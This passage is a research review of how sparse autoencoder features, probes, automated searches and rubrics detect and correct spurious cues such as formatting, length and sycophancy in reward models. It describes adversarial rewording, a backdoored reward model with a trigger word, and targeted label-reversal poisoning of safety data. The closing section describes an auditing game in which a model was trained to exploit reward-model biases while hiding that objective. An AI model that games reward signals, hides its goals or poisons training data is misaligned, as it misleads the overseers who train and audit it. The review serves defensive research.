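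### Labels that miss the formatting

The matched pairs also provide a rare check on feature labels, because they show that a feature responds to markup regardless of its label. Sun and colleagues list five of the features they found, with automatic descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features. Only one of the five descriptions mentions formatting. A feature that fires on the double asterisks around bold text is labeled "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Another, which fires on headings and code blocks, has a label about software installation.

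These labels make some sense, since installation guides contain many headings and code blocks. But a reviewer who searched the labels for formatting would have missed most of these features, even though Markdown should be among the easiest cues to recognise. The researchers found the features only because they already knew which cue to look for and could build pairs around it.

### Politeness

To test whether the method works on cues other than formatting, Sun and colleagues took 200 plain-text pairs from RM-Bench's mathematics and code questions, where one answer is objectively wrong. They had GPT-4.1 mini add small courtesies, such as "glad to help", to the wrong answers, which lowered the reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. They then used new pairs that differed only in politeness to select features, and ablating those features raised accuracy to 66.0%.

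The design is clean because a courtesy can't make a wrong calculation right. But in 200 pairs, the drop is a net change of only nine answers and the recovery a net change of only ten. The experiment covers one reward model, and Sun and colleagues don't report the ablated model's accuracy on the original pairs. If that also rose, to 70% for example, the courtesies would still be lowering the model's accuracy by several points.

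### How much depends on the choice of features

The choice of matched pairs affects which ten features are selected, and it affects the benefit of ablating them more. The table shows Sun and colleagues' results from changing the pairs on one reward model.

| Pairs used to select features | Features shared with the main selection | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 synthetic | 3 of 10 | −8.1 | −4.6 | +0.8 |
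| 100 synthetic | 6 of 10 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 500 synthetic (main selection) | 10 of 10 | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| 1,000 synthetic | 9 of 10 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +6.8 |
| 500 from RM-Bench | 7 of 10 | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that results with 100 or more pairs are comparable to the main ones. That holds for overall accuracy, but on Hard comparisons the gain with 100 pairs is less than a sixth of the gain with 500. The last row has the largest gain, perhaps because its pairs came from the same benchmark used for testing.

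Features also transfer imperfectly between reward models. When Sun and colleagues applied the features they had selected on one model to five others built on Llama 3.1, Hard accuracy rose on all five, but overall accuracy fell on four. The Tulu 3 reward model had the worst result, with overall accuracy falling from 66.5% to 60.0% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. Features selected on the Tulu model itself had raised its overall accuracy to 68.1%.

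The Tulu model's Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. It now did better when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, so the ablation had turned a preference for style into a mild preference against it. This would have looked like the greatest success of the five to someone who checked only Hard accuracy. A developer who reuses a published list of "formatting features" should therefore test the edited model on pairs where the better response is the formatted one.

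### A weak comparison with dense activations

Sun and colleagues argue that the sparse features are necessary, because the same pairs gave much worse results without them. For comparison, they averaged the difference in dense activations between Markdown and plain responses, then subtracted this average from the activations of every response. Overall accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to guessing.

The method subtracts the same vector from every response, whether plain or heavily formatted. Subtracting it from a plain response removes formatting the response never had and pushes the activations outside the range the reward model was trained on. On two of the six models, Hard accuracy rose above 80% and Easy accuracy fell to about 20%, which is a strong preference against elaborate responses. A less crude edit would remove only as much of the Markdown direction as each response contains, as methods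 that project out a linear probe do. The comparison shows that one careless edit fails, but it doesn't establish that dense activations are unsuitable for removing formatting bias.

### Detecting responses that someone has altered

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses known changes for a different purpose, to recognise from SAE features when someone has altered a pair of responses in a way that reverses their ranking. The researchers start with pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, alter them, and keep the versions that it then ranks wrongly. One kind of change rewords both responses, a few influential words at a time, until the ranking reverses. Another adds a sentence of warning to the better response and a sentence of praise to the worse one. A third puts a trigger word in the prompt given to a reward model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on corrupted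 data.

On HH-RLHF, rewording reversed 41% of the correct rankings of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and added sentences reversed 36%. The added praise is clearly a spurious cue, since claiming to be helpful doesn't make a response helpful. The added warnings are less clearly spurious, because a reader could reasonably mark down a correct answer that ends with a false warning. The researchers assume that people would still prefer the better response.

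To build the detector, the researchers trained an SAE on the reward model's activations and recorded how much each feature differed between the two responses in a pair. They then trained a small network on labelled examples to distinguish altered pairs from original ones. They trained a second network to do the same using dense activations. In an appendix, they report testing both networks on changes that were absent from the training examples.

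| Change to the pair | Accuracy with dense activations | Accuracy with SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording by GPT-4o | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Rewording by Claude, not in the training examples | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| Added sentences | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Added sentences with new wording | 54.9% | 83.1% |

The SAE features keep their large advantage on new variants, but the detector loses about half of its lead over guessing when a different language model does the rewording. Much of what it learned must have been specific to GPT-4o's edits. For added sentences, the SAE detector still ranked altered pairs above original ones almost as reliably as before (AUC fell only from 0.984 to 0.975), so its lower accuracy comes mainly from a badly placed threshold, which a few new labelled examples could correct.

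The comparison may also have been unfair to the dense activations. The researchers compute the SAE features for each token and then average them over the response, so a feature that fires on only a few reworded tokens still affects the average. For the dense version, they average the activations themselves, and small changes in different directions can cancel out. Two other dense detectors in the appendix also stayed near chance on rewording, but neither processed the tokens one at a time.

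Above all, the detector needs labelled examples of the change. It can warn a developer about a kind of manipulation the developer has already simulated. It can also highlight the words responsible, which worked well for added sentences and trigger words but less well for rewording. It doesn't produce a list of named cues, because the researchers didn't describe the features in words.

### Correcting the altered rankings

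*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tests two ways of repairing the rankings. The simpler one suppresses the 200 features whose activation the changes increase most, much as SteerRM does. The other leaves the reward model's activations unchanged and corrects its score by adding a weighted sum of rescaled SAE features, with weights learned from labelled pairs. The table shows results on HH-RLHF for a reward model with 4 billion parameters, along with accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, which measures side effects.

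| | Reworded pairs corrected | Pairs with added sentences corrected | Original pairs still correct | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 200 features suppressed | 44% | 61% | 75–77% | 58–60% |
| Learned correction | 33% | 95% | 94% | 83% |

The first row follows from how the researchers chose the pairs. Suppressing features corrected about half of the altered pairs but introduced errors on about a quarter of the original ones, and it seriously hurt performance elsewhere. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it corrected fewer pairs (25% to 30%) and did less damage, lowering RewardBench 2 accuracy from 87% to 81%.

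Most of that damage probably comes from the SAE rather than from suppressing the features. On the smaller model, RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by nearly the same amount no matter which change the researchers had selected the features for. Accuracy on safety questions stayed at about 92%, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 73% to between 31% and 37%. The researchers trained the SAE only on HH-RLHF, which is mostly about helpful and harmless conversation, so it may reconstruct mathematical text badly. A developer who wants to ablate features in a deployed reward model would need an SAE trained on every kind of text the model has to score.

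Another reason for caution is that, on the reward model with the planted trigger, suppressing 200 random features corrected 34.8% of reworded pairs, almost as many as suppressing the selected ones (35.4%). This is probably partly because the rewording stops as soon as the ranking reverses, which leaves the two scores almost equal, so any disturbance will put some pairs back in the right order. Suppressing the selected features worked much better than suppressing random ones for added sentences (50.4% against 27.0%) and for the trigger word (95.1% against 14.1%). A recovery rate therefore means little without a random control, which Sun and colleagues don't report for Markdown.

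The learned correction is the better repair for added sentences. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it corrected 81% of pairs with familiar sentences and 69% of pairs with unfamiliar ones. It was less successful on rewording. An equivalent correction built on dense activations did worse than the SAE version, but it still corrected 75% of pairs with added sentences on the model with the planted trigger, compared with 92% for the SAE version.

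### Choosing training pairs by their features

Features can also guide changes to the training data. In *SAFER*, the researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety preference pairs and fitted an SAE to their activations. Write hᵢ⁺ for the total activation of feature i on chosen responses and hᵢ⁻ for its total on rejected ones. The feature's contrast score is

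sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

The constant C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With C = 100, totals of 300 and 100 give a score of 0.4, while totals of 3 and 1 give about 0.02.

GPT-4o then rated the highest-contrast features from 1 to 5 for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. They scored each preference pair by how much more active the safe features were on the chosen response than on the rejected one, relative to the unsafe features and adjusted for length. They corrupted the data by reversing the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, then trained a new reward model on it. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models, after they reversed 5% of the labels for the smaller model.

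| How the researchers chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By the reward model's own scores | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By GPT-4o mini's ratings of the pairs | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Selection by features did the most damage to safety and none to chat, whereas selection by the reward model's scores damaged both. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. The features clearly identify the pairs from which the reward model learns about safety. The weak result for GPT-4o mini suggests that having a language model rate the pairs isn't an easy substitute, although a stronger model or a better prompt might have done more.

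Cleaning the data is the more useful application for a developer, but the gains are small. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs, safety accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.2% on the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% on the larger one. Deleting other amounts helped less. Deleting random pairs gave accuracies from 91.2% to 93.0% on the smaller model, so part of the improvement could be variation between training runs.

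Some low-scoring pairs also look sound. One user asked how to poison the atmosphere in a story. The chosen response gave writing advice, and the rejected one was a refusal that treated the request as a real poisoning. This pair got a negative score, apparently because refusals activate the safe features. Deleting such pairs during cleaning could teach a reward model to favour refusals in general, which would add a spurious cue to the data.

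*SAFER* comes closest to searching for unknown cues when it filters its features. Its contrast score finds every feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, and a GPT-4o rating then removes those unrelated to safety, which the researchers describe as spurious patterns. Someone looking for spurious cues would want to examine the removed features.

### Flattery and other cues

All these researchers knew the cue or topic before they examined the features. Their results are therefore evidence about confirming and removing known cues, not about discovering new ones. Confirming a cue doesn't require features, since matched pairs work with any reward model, but features give researchers a place to intervene.

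The three studies also cover a narrow range of cues. The formatting test is the most thorough, the politeness test is small, and the test of added praise depends on labelled examples. None of the studies isolates length, confident tone or flattery. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) includes controlled tests of length and sycophancy, but its reward model uses factored representations instead of a sparse dictionary.

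*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing flattery with sparse features. It names seven cues in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It then trains an SAE-like network on the differences between chosen and rejected responses, with one feature reserved for each cue. Training pushes each reserved feature to follow a measurement of the text, such as the word count. For every cue except hedging, it also pushes the feature to move in the right direction when a rewrite adds or removes the cue.

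This extra supervision was necessary. On new pairs, the reserved features had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measurements of their cues. When Liu, Miao and colleagues looked for the best-matching feature for each cue in an ordinary SAE trained on the same pairs, the average correlation was only 0.26. A larger dictionary might do better, but for most of these cues, a reviewer reading through that SAE would have found no single feature that tracked the cue closely. This is a reason to doubt that flattery or length will show up as a single readable feature.

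To weaken a cue, Liu, Miao and colleagues find the direction in the dense activations that varies with the reserved feature, and reduce the reward's dependence on that direction. For a new dataset, they rank the cues by influence on the scores and correct up to four, without using the preference labels. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, whose seven kinds of superficial bias include sycophancy. The features helped to identify the cues but were much less useful for removing them. When the researchers corrected along the SAE's own decoder directions instead, with one cue per dataset, the gains were only about half a point, compared with about six on these two benchmarks for the main method.

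The largest gain was on 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. Liu, Miao and colleagues kept only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% on this test, so a higher score could mean either that the model has stopped relying on length or that it has begun to penalise length. The Hard comparisons have the same weakness when considered without the Easy ones. However, the method limits the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs to two percentage points, which rules out the worst overcorrections.

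It is unclear whether the feature called "sycophancy" measures sycophancy. For one reward model, it ranked as the most influential cue on the Hard comparisons, although the style variants in RM-Bench differ in length and Markdown, not in flattery. The feature may respond to elaborate answers in general. It may also respond to compliance, since some wrong answers in RM-Bench go along with harmful requests that the right answers refuse.

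A convincing test of flattery would need pairs with and without a compliment, but also users who are right and users who are wrong, with an agreeing and a disagreeing response for each. Features selected only from pairs in which agreement is a fault could respond to any agreement, including agreement with a user who is right.

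## Comparisons with methods that use no sparse dictionary

Sparse features make spurious cues easier to catch only if they improve on simpler methods, such as matched pairs, linear probes and language models that compare responses. Few researchers have tried both kinds of method on the same reward model, so most comparisons are indirect.

### Removing a cue with one direction

Fein and colleagues measured several biases in five reward models. Four were recent, three from Skywork's second series (including the model then leading RewardBench 2) and one from AllenAI. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

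The test for length bias used many school mathematics questions, each with a correct and a wrong solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). A language model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored padding would prefer the correct solution equally often with and without it. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution.

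| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones and mostly scored the longer one higher. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a wrong solution above a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but not one large enough to rank a wrong solution above a correct one.

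A simple correlation between length and score would have hidden this. On RewardBench 2, all four newer models give higher scores to longer responses on average, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, perhaps because longer responses there are often better. A reviewer who found a positively weighted length feature in one of these models could also wrongly conclude that the model rewards padding, when it actually penalizes padding on mathematics.

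The last column of the table shows the effect of a linear probe. Fein and colleagues take the dense activations h at the reward model's final layer, just before it computes the score. The probe's direction p is the difference between the average activations with and without the cue, rescaled to length 1. To correct a score, they remove the part of the response's activations that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

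The strength α is 1 for complete removal. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, r = w · h, the correction lowers it by α(p · h)(w · p). For example, if a long response has p · h = 3, a short one has p · h = 1, and w · p = 0.5, complete removal lowers the long response's score by 1.5 points and the short one's by 0.5. The correction varies with the response, whereas Sun and colleagues subtracted a fixed vector when they compared SteerRM with dense activations. A developer can get the same scores by editing w once instead of changing the activations. Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer also edits only these final weights.

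The probe worked well on expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the correction, the average penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model. The corrected models mostly favoured direct wording on questions they ranked correctly and hedged wording on questions they ranked wrongly, as they should. Among the exceptions was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which still favoured direct wording 61% of the time on school mathematics questions it got wrong.

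Results for position bias, a preference for answers at a certain place in a list of options, were more mixed. On school mathematics, the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but for Skywork's Llama model it stayed at about 7.6. Fein and colleagues class position bias as linearly correctable, but this holds for only some of the models.

A probe can also remove something useful. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. For the AllenAI model, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with the correction at half strength but fell to 0.10 at full strength. For Skywork's larger Qwen model, full strength worked best and raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. The main corrections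 barely reduced general accuracy. With several applied together, the five models' average score on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Why agreement with the user is harder

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added to each question a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They counted only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

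Removing a direction for agreement did not solve the problem. On one set of questions, Skywork's larger Qwen model's acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its acceptance of correct suggestions on questions it had originally got wrong also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The AllenAI model got worse in both respects on school mathematics. Its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its acceptance of correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

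To see why, Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final-layer activations. The classifiers for length, uncertainty and position were trained to detect the cue, while those for sycophancy were trained to distinguish agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a user who was right. The researchers then removed the direction each classifier had used and trained another. The table shows the range of AUC across the five reward models, where 0.5 is chance level.

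| What the classifier had to recognise | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

From the start, a linear classifier has trouble distinguishing agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are mistaken. This is a serious problem for any linear readout, including SARM's. A reviewer might find a feature labelled "agrees with the user" with a large positive weight, but lowering that weight would also reduce the reward for agreeing with users who are right. The reviewer needs a separate feature for giving in to a mistaken user. Each SAE feature starts as a linear function of the dense activations, so a single feature is unlikely to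 separate the two cases if a trained linear classifier can't.

Several features together might still separate the cases, although the reviewer would then have to recognise a pattern across their weights. An earlier layer might also preserve a distinction that the final layer loses. SARM's dictionary is at the middle layer, which Fein and colleagues did not test. Their result also concerns agreement, not compliments. Opening praise such as "What an insightful question!" is a visible phrase, much like "I'm not entirely sure", and may well have its own direction and feature.

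Fein and colleagues also class model style as resistant to linear correction. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable a response was under that model compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but all four newer reward models tended to score text typical of Qwen2.5-7B higher, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.37. Part of this may be legitimate, since text that is probable under a capable model may also be better. The evidence that style resists correction is weaker than for sycophancy, because removing one direction left little style information for a second classifier to detect. Style would still be hard to catch by reading feature labels, since few readers could describe what makes a response typical of Qwen.

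### Searching for biases with language models

Researchers can only use a probe to check for a cue they already suspect. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) looked for unknown cues in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, using only a reward model's inputs and scores. They wrote 20 topics, such as requests for the assistant's political opinions, and generated user prompts for each. They then gave a language model several responses to a prompt, along with their scores, and had it propose properties that were more common in the high-scoring responses. Their instructions didn't mention bias, so that the model wouldn't simply list known biases from its training data.

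They then tested each proposed property with matched pairs. A second language model rewrote responses to add or remove the property while changing as little else as possible. A property counted as a bias if the reward model scored responses with it higher on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually preferred the response without it. The search kept the most promising properties, generated variations on them and tested those too. Final checks used rewrites by three different models to reduce the risk that one model's unintended changes explained the result.

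The search on Skywork's Llama model produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 held up on new prompts. The most surprising was a preference for three spaces between words. After a typo appeared in one sampled response, the search tried spelling errors and then repeated words, which both lowered the score, and then extra spacing, which raised it. Another candidate was an unsourced quotation from a named official about an event that never happened. When Wang and colleagues tested invented details more generally, the reward model scored responses with such details 2.5 points higher on average, while the judge preferred those responses only 16% of the time.

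One confirmed bias is close to flattery. When users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that praised their vigilance as "responsible skepticism". The search found this form of sycophancy by looking at a narrow set of prompts, without anyone specifying it in advance. Narrow prompts also revealed a formatting preference. The same reward model showed no preference for or against lists over a broad mixture of prompts but strongly favoured them in answers to how-to questions, where they are often appropriate.

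Not every confirmed bias is clearly a fault. One favors responses that suggest seeing a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, which some readers would consider good advice. The definition of a bias also depends on Claude's judgment, so the search will miss any bias that Claude shares with the reward model.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the search misses biases by planting three in a reward model: affirmative openings, headings and lists. The first step of the search often proposed the right property even when the property's effect on the score was small compared with random noise. It did much worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the property. They ran only ten trials per condition, but this weakness is important because a cue that ordinary responses rarely contain, such as the web addresses in the early LessWrong study, could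 go unnoticed unless a variation happens to reach it.

Wang and colleagues report that their first attempts to find undesirable SAE features that raise the reward were "not as fruitful", though they still consider the approach viable. This is the closest to a direct comparison for discovery in reward models, but they give no details of the attempts, so it is only weak evidence against SAEs.

He and colleagues tried to make this kind of explanation reusable with RewardExplainer. They trained a small language model first to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of why one response outscored another, then to favour explanations that passed their two-way editing test over ones that failed. They also tested an older method that chooses explanations from a fixed list of properties. Only 19% to 23% of its explanations passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's open-ended ones. A fixed list evidently leaves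 out much of what these reward models respond to.

Fifty pairs scored by one reward model yielded six possible biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. These are more specific than "length" or "confidence", but not surprising. The explainer's training data also included two datasets built around known biases, so the search was not entirely unprompted.

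To test whether knowing the six biases was useful, He and colleagues inserted them into rejected responses and trained the reward models further on the resulting data. For the model in which they had found the biases, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases. For a newer Skywork model, accuracy was only 0.4 points higher with the targeted data than with ordinary data.

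OpenAI's ARGO method summarises a whole reward model as a written grading guide. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write these guides, giving it a higher reward when a second language model, following the guide, made the same choices as the reward model. They applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies.

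The guide for the ordinary users' reward model listed preferences for an "affirmative, confident tone" that confirms the user's view and for concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The experts' guide put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions. Such a summary is much quicker to read than thousands of feature labels, and it describes sycophancy directly. But it only predicts the reward model's choices, and for the ordinary users' model the guides reached about 76% agreement. Sodhi and colleagues did not edit responses to check that each listed preference affects the score, so a guide could include a plausible but false preference if its other lines predict well.

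### Methods that start from a list of cues

Neurons are another alternative to SAE features. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) chose five cues that a program can count: length, paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They found the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with each count over 500 responses, and fixed those neurons at their median values. The fixed neurons made up 1.7% of the neurons in a 2-billion-parameter reward model and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX, a larger model.

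The intervention had little effect on accuracy. On RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. A simple length penalty raised FsfairX's Hard accuracy to 59.6% and its overall accuracy from 71.3% to 73.0%, though it lowered Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 82.4%. Shinoda and colleagues present avoiding such trade-offs as an advantage, but their intervention may have avoided them partly because it changed so little. SteerRM's average gain on Hard comparisons was larger, at 7.3 points, but the two studies mostly used different reward models. Most of the neurons linked to the cues were in early layers, as were most of SteerRM's Markdown features.

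A grading rubric can also supply the named quantities that SAEs are meant to provide. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, into 329 criteria. Their experiments used the 89 that varied enough to matter. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. They fitted the weights to rankings that a language model produced, guided by the constitution.

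The formula has the same form as SARM's, but each term is named before it is scored. An SAE's labels are guesses about what activates a feature, whereas a criterion is the instruction the grader follows. The grader can still misapply it, but the reviewer knows what each number was supposed to measure.

This made an unwanted incentive easy to see. The reward fitted to Gemma 3's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the sycophancy weight with a penalty and fine-tuned models on the responses that scored highest under the revised reward. The models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it.

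The rubric succeeds where the linear probe struggled because its grader compares the response with new responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checks whether the substance changes. The final score is linear, but it uses information from this comparison that is hard to read from one response's activations. Scoring this way requires more computation, and someone had to include sycophancy in the rubric first.

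Gaebler and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the labels in a task that involved recommending one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They reversed preferences that went against the stereotype, with increasing probability. Policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as the corruption increased, and the effect carried over to film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric-based reward hardly changed.

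The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently but none that records which gender benefits, which limits how much of this bias the reward model can learn from the labels. However, a reviewer reading the weights might never notice that the labels were biased. The protection depends on the rubric leaving out the harmful distinction. SARM has no such limit, because its lower layers also learn from the labels.

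None of these studies tested an SAE alongside its own method in any detail. The table compares what each requires.

| Method | Does someone have to name the cue first? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Fein and colleagues) | Yes | About 500 labelled examples for most cues |
| Automated search (Wang and colleagues) | No | Language-model calls to rewrite and judge responses |
| RewardExplainer (He and colleagues) | No | Rewriting responses and training an explainer |
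| ARGO (Sodhi and colleagues) | No | Up to about 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning |
| Neuron intervention (Shinoda and colleagues) | Yes, and it must be countable | 500 responses and 100 tuning runs |
| Rubric-based reward (Gaebler and colleagues) | Yes, in the rubric | Grading every response on 89 criteria |

### Direct tests of SAEs against simple probes

In the largest direct comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers, not reward models, on a language model's activations for 113 tasks, such as recognising grammatical sentences or front-page headlines. Some classifiers used up to 128 SAE features, chosen because they differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the dense activations.

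They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the available baseline methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data. They chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no overall advantage when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, although a small set of meaningful features might be expected to help in these conditions.

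SAE classifiers often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French prompts. Its label didn't indicate that it was mostly limited to English. Another feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

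Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported similar negative results in March 2025. They trained probes to recognise harmful intent in user prompts. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on prompts unlike the training data. Probes built on SAE features did noticeably worse on those prompts. As a result, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues reply that such tests supply the concept and the labels, and that a method that learns directly from labels is hard to beat. They expect SAEs to do best at discovering concepts that have not been specified in advance. Removing a known length bias from a reward model resembles these tests, but discovering an unsuspected preference for triple spaces does not.

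Kantamneni and colleagues also report two cases that test the reply, in which SAE features revealed problems in the data that they had not been looking for. One dataset asked classifiers to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI text usually ended in a full stop, while the human text more often ended in a space. A reviewer of a reward model would hope to notice this kind of spurious cue, and it would matter for SARM because SARM reads features at the last token of a response.

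The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels were ungrammatical. A vote among three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong.

In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary classifier would have revealed the same problem. When they ran the classifier for AI text over 2.8 million tokens of other writing, it was most active on punctuation. So SAEs were not necessary, though the researchers already knew the answer when they tried the simpler method. An ordinary classifier also combines everything useful for the task into one direction, while an SAE can list several cues separately, which is useful when a reward model relies on length, lists and agreement at once.

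The CoLA case also favours SAEs on the sentences with wrong labels, where the single feature was considerably more accurate than the dense classifier. One likely reason is that Kantamneni and colleagues used the labels only to select the feature and set a threshold, so errors in the labels had little effect on it, whereas they fitted all the dense classifier's weights to those labels. Preference data has a similar problem when people reliably choose the worse response. A feature learned from ordinary text could preserve a distinction that the labels obscure, provided that preference training leaves the layers beneath it unchanged, which SARM's does not.

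Wang and colleagues' automated search challenges Peng and colleagues' reply more strongly than the probing results do. It found cues nobody had named and confirmed them with matched pairs, without examining the reward model's internals. SAEs may still have an advantage for rare cues, since an SAE can process far more text than a language model can compare at once, but none of these studies tested both methods on the same reward model with the same budget.

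### Why one study found a large advantage for SAEs

These negative results seem to conflict with *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, where SAE features detected reworded responses with about 95% accuracy and dense activations performed close to chance. Differences in how the studies combined tokens probably explain much of the gap.

Kantamneni and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. When they used only the last token of a text, SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they took each feature's maximum over all tokens but kept the baselines on the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. They then gave the dense activations a classifier that learns which tokens to attend to, and the figure fell to 8.7%, which means more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

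Averaging over the response, as the preference-instability study did, can put dense activations at a similar disadvantage. If rewording adds 1 to a dense activation at one token and subtracts 1 at another, the average doesn't change. But if the SAE has a separate feature for each change, both features fire and both averages rise, because SAE activations are normally nonnegative.

The tasks differed too. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for concepts such as grammar or place names, which often have a clear direction in the dense activations. The preference-instability study looked for traces of small edits chosen because they reversed the reward model's ranking. Such edits may share no concept and may leave only faint, scattered changes, which suits a detector that combines many features. That study's SAE was also trained on the tested reward model's activations, on the same kind of conversation,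 whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used public, general-purpose SAEs.

The SAE advantage may therefore be real for recognising familiar kinds of tampering, but it is not evidence about discovering unknown cues.

### A blind audit of a policy

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game to test whether people could discover a language model's hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams investigated the model, which its developers had trained to exploit systematic biases in reward models while concealing that it did so. The teams did not know the objective, so they faced much the same uncertainty as a reviewer who doesn't know which cue to look for.

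The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the objective, using SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. This result is encouraging for audits with full access, but it doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed and how much the data did. The training data included documents that described the reward-model biases, so a team could learn a great deal by searching for the right words. A developer's preference data contains no such description of its faults. Sheshadri and colleagues have since released a similar model and its datasets so that others can compare auditing methods. Auditors could use these to test SAEs without the data, or the data without SAEs.

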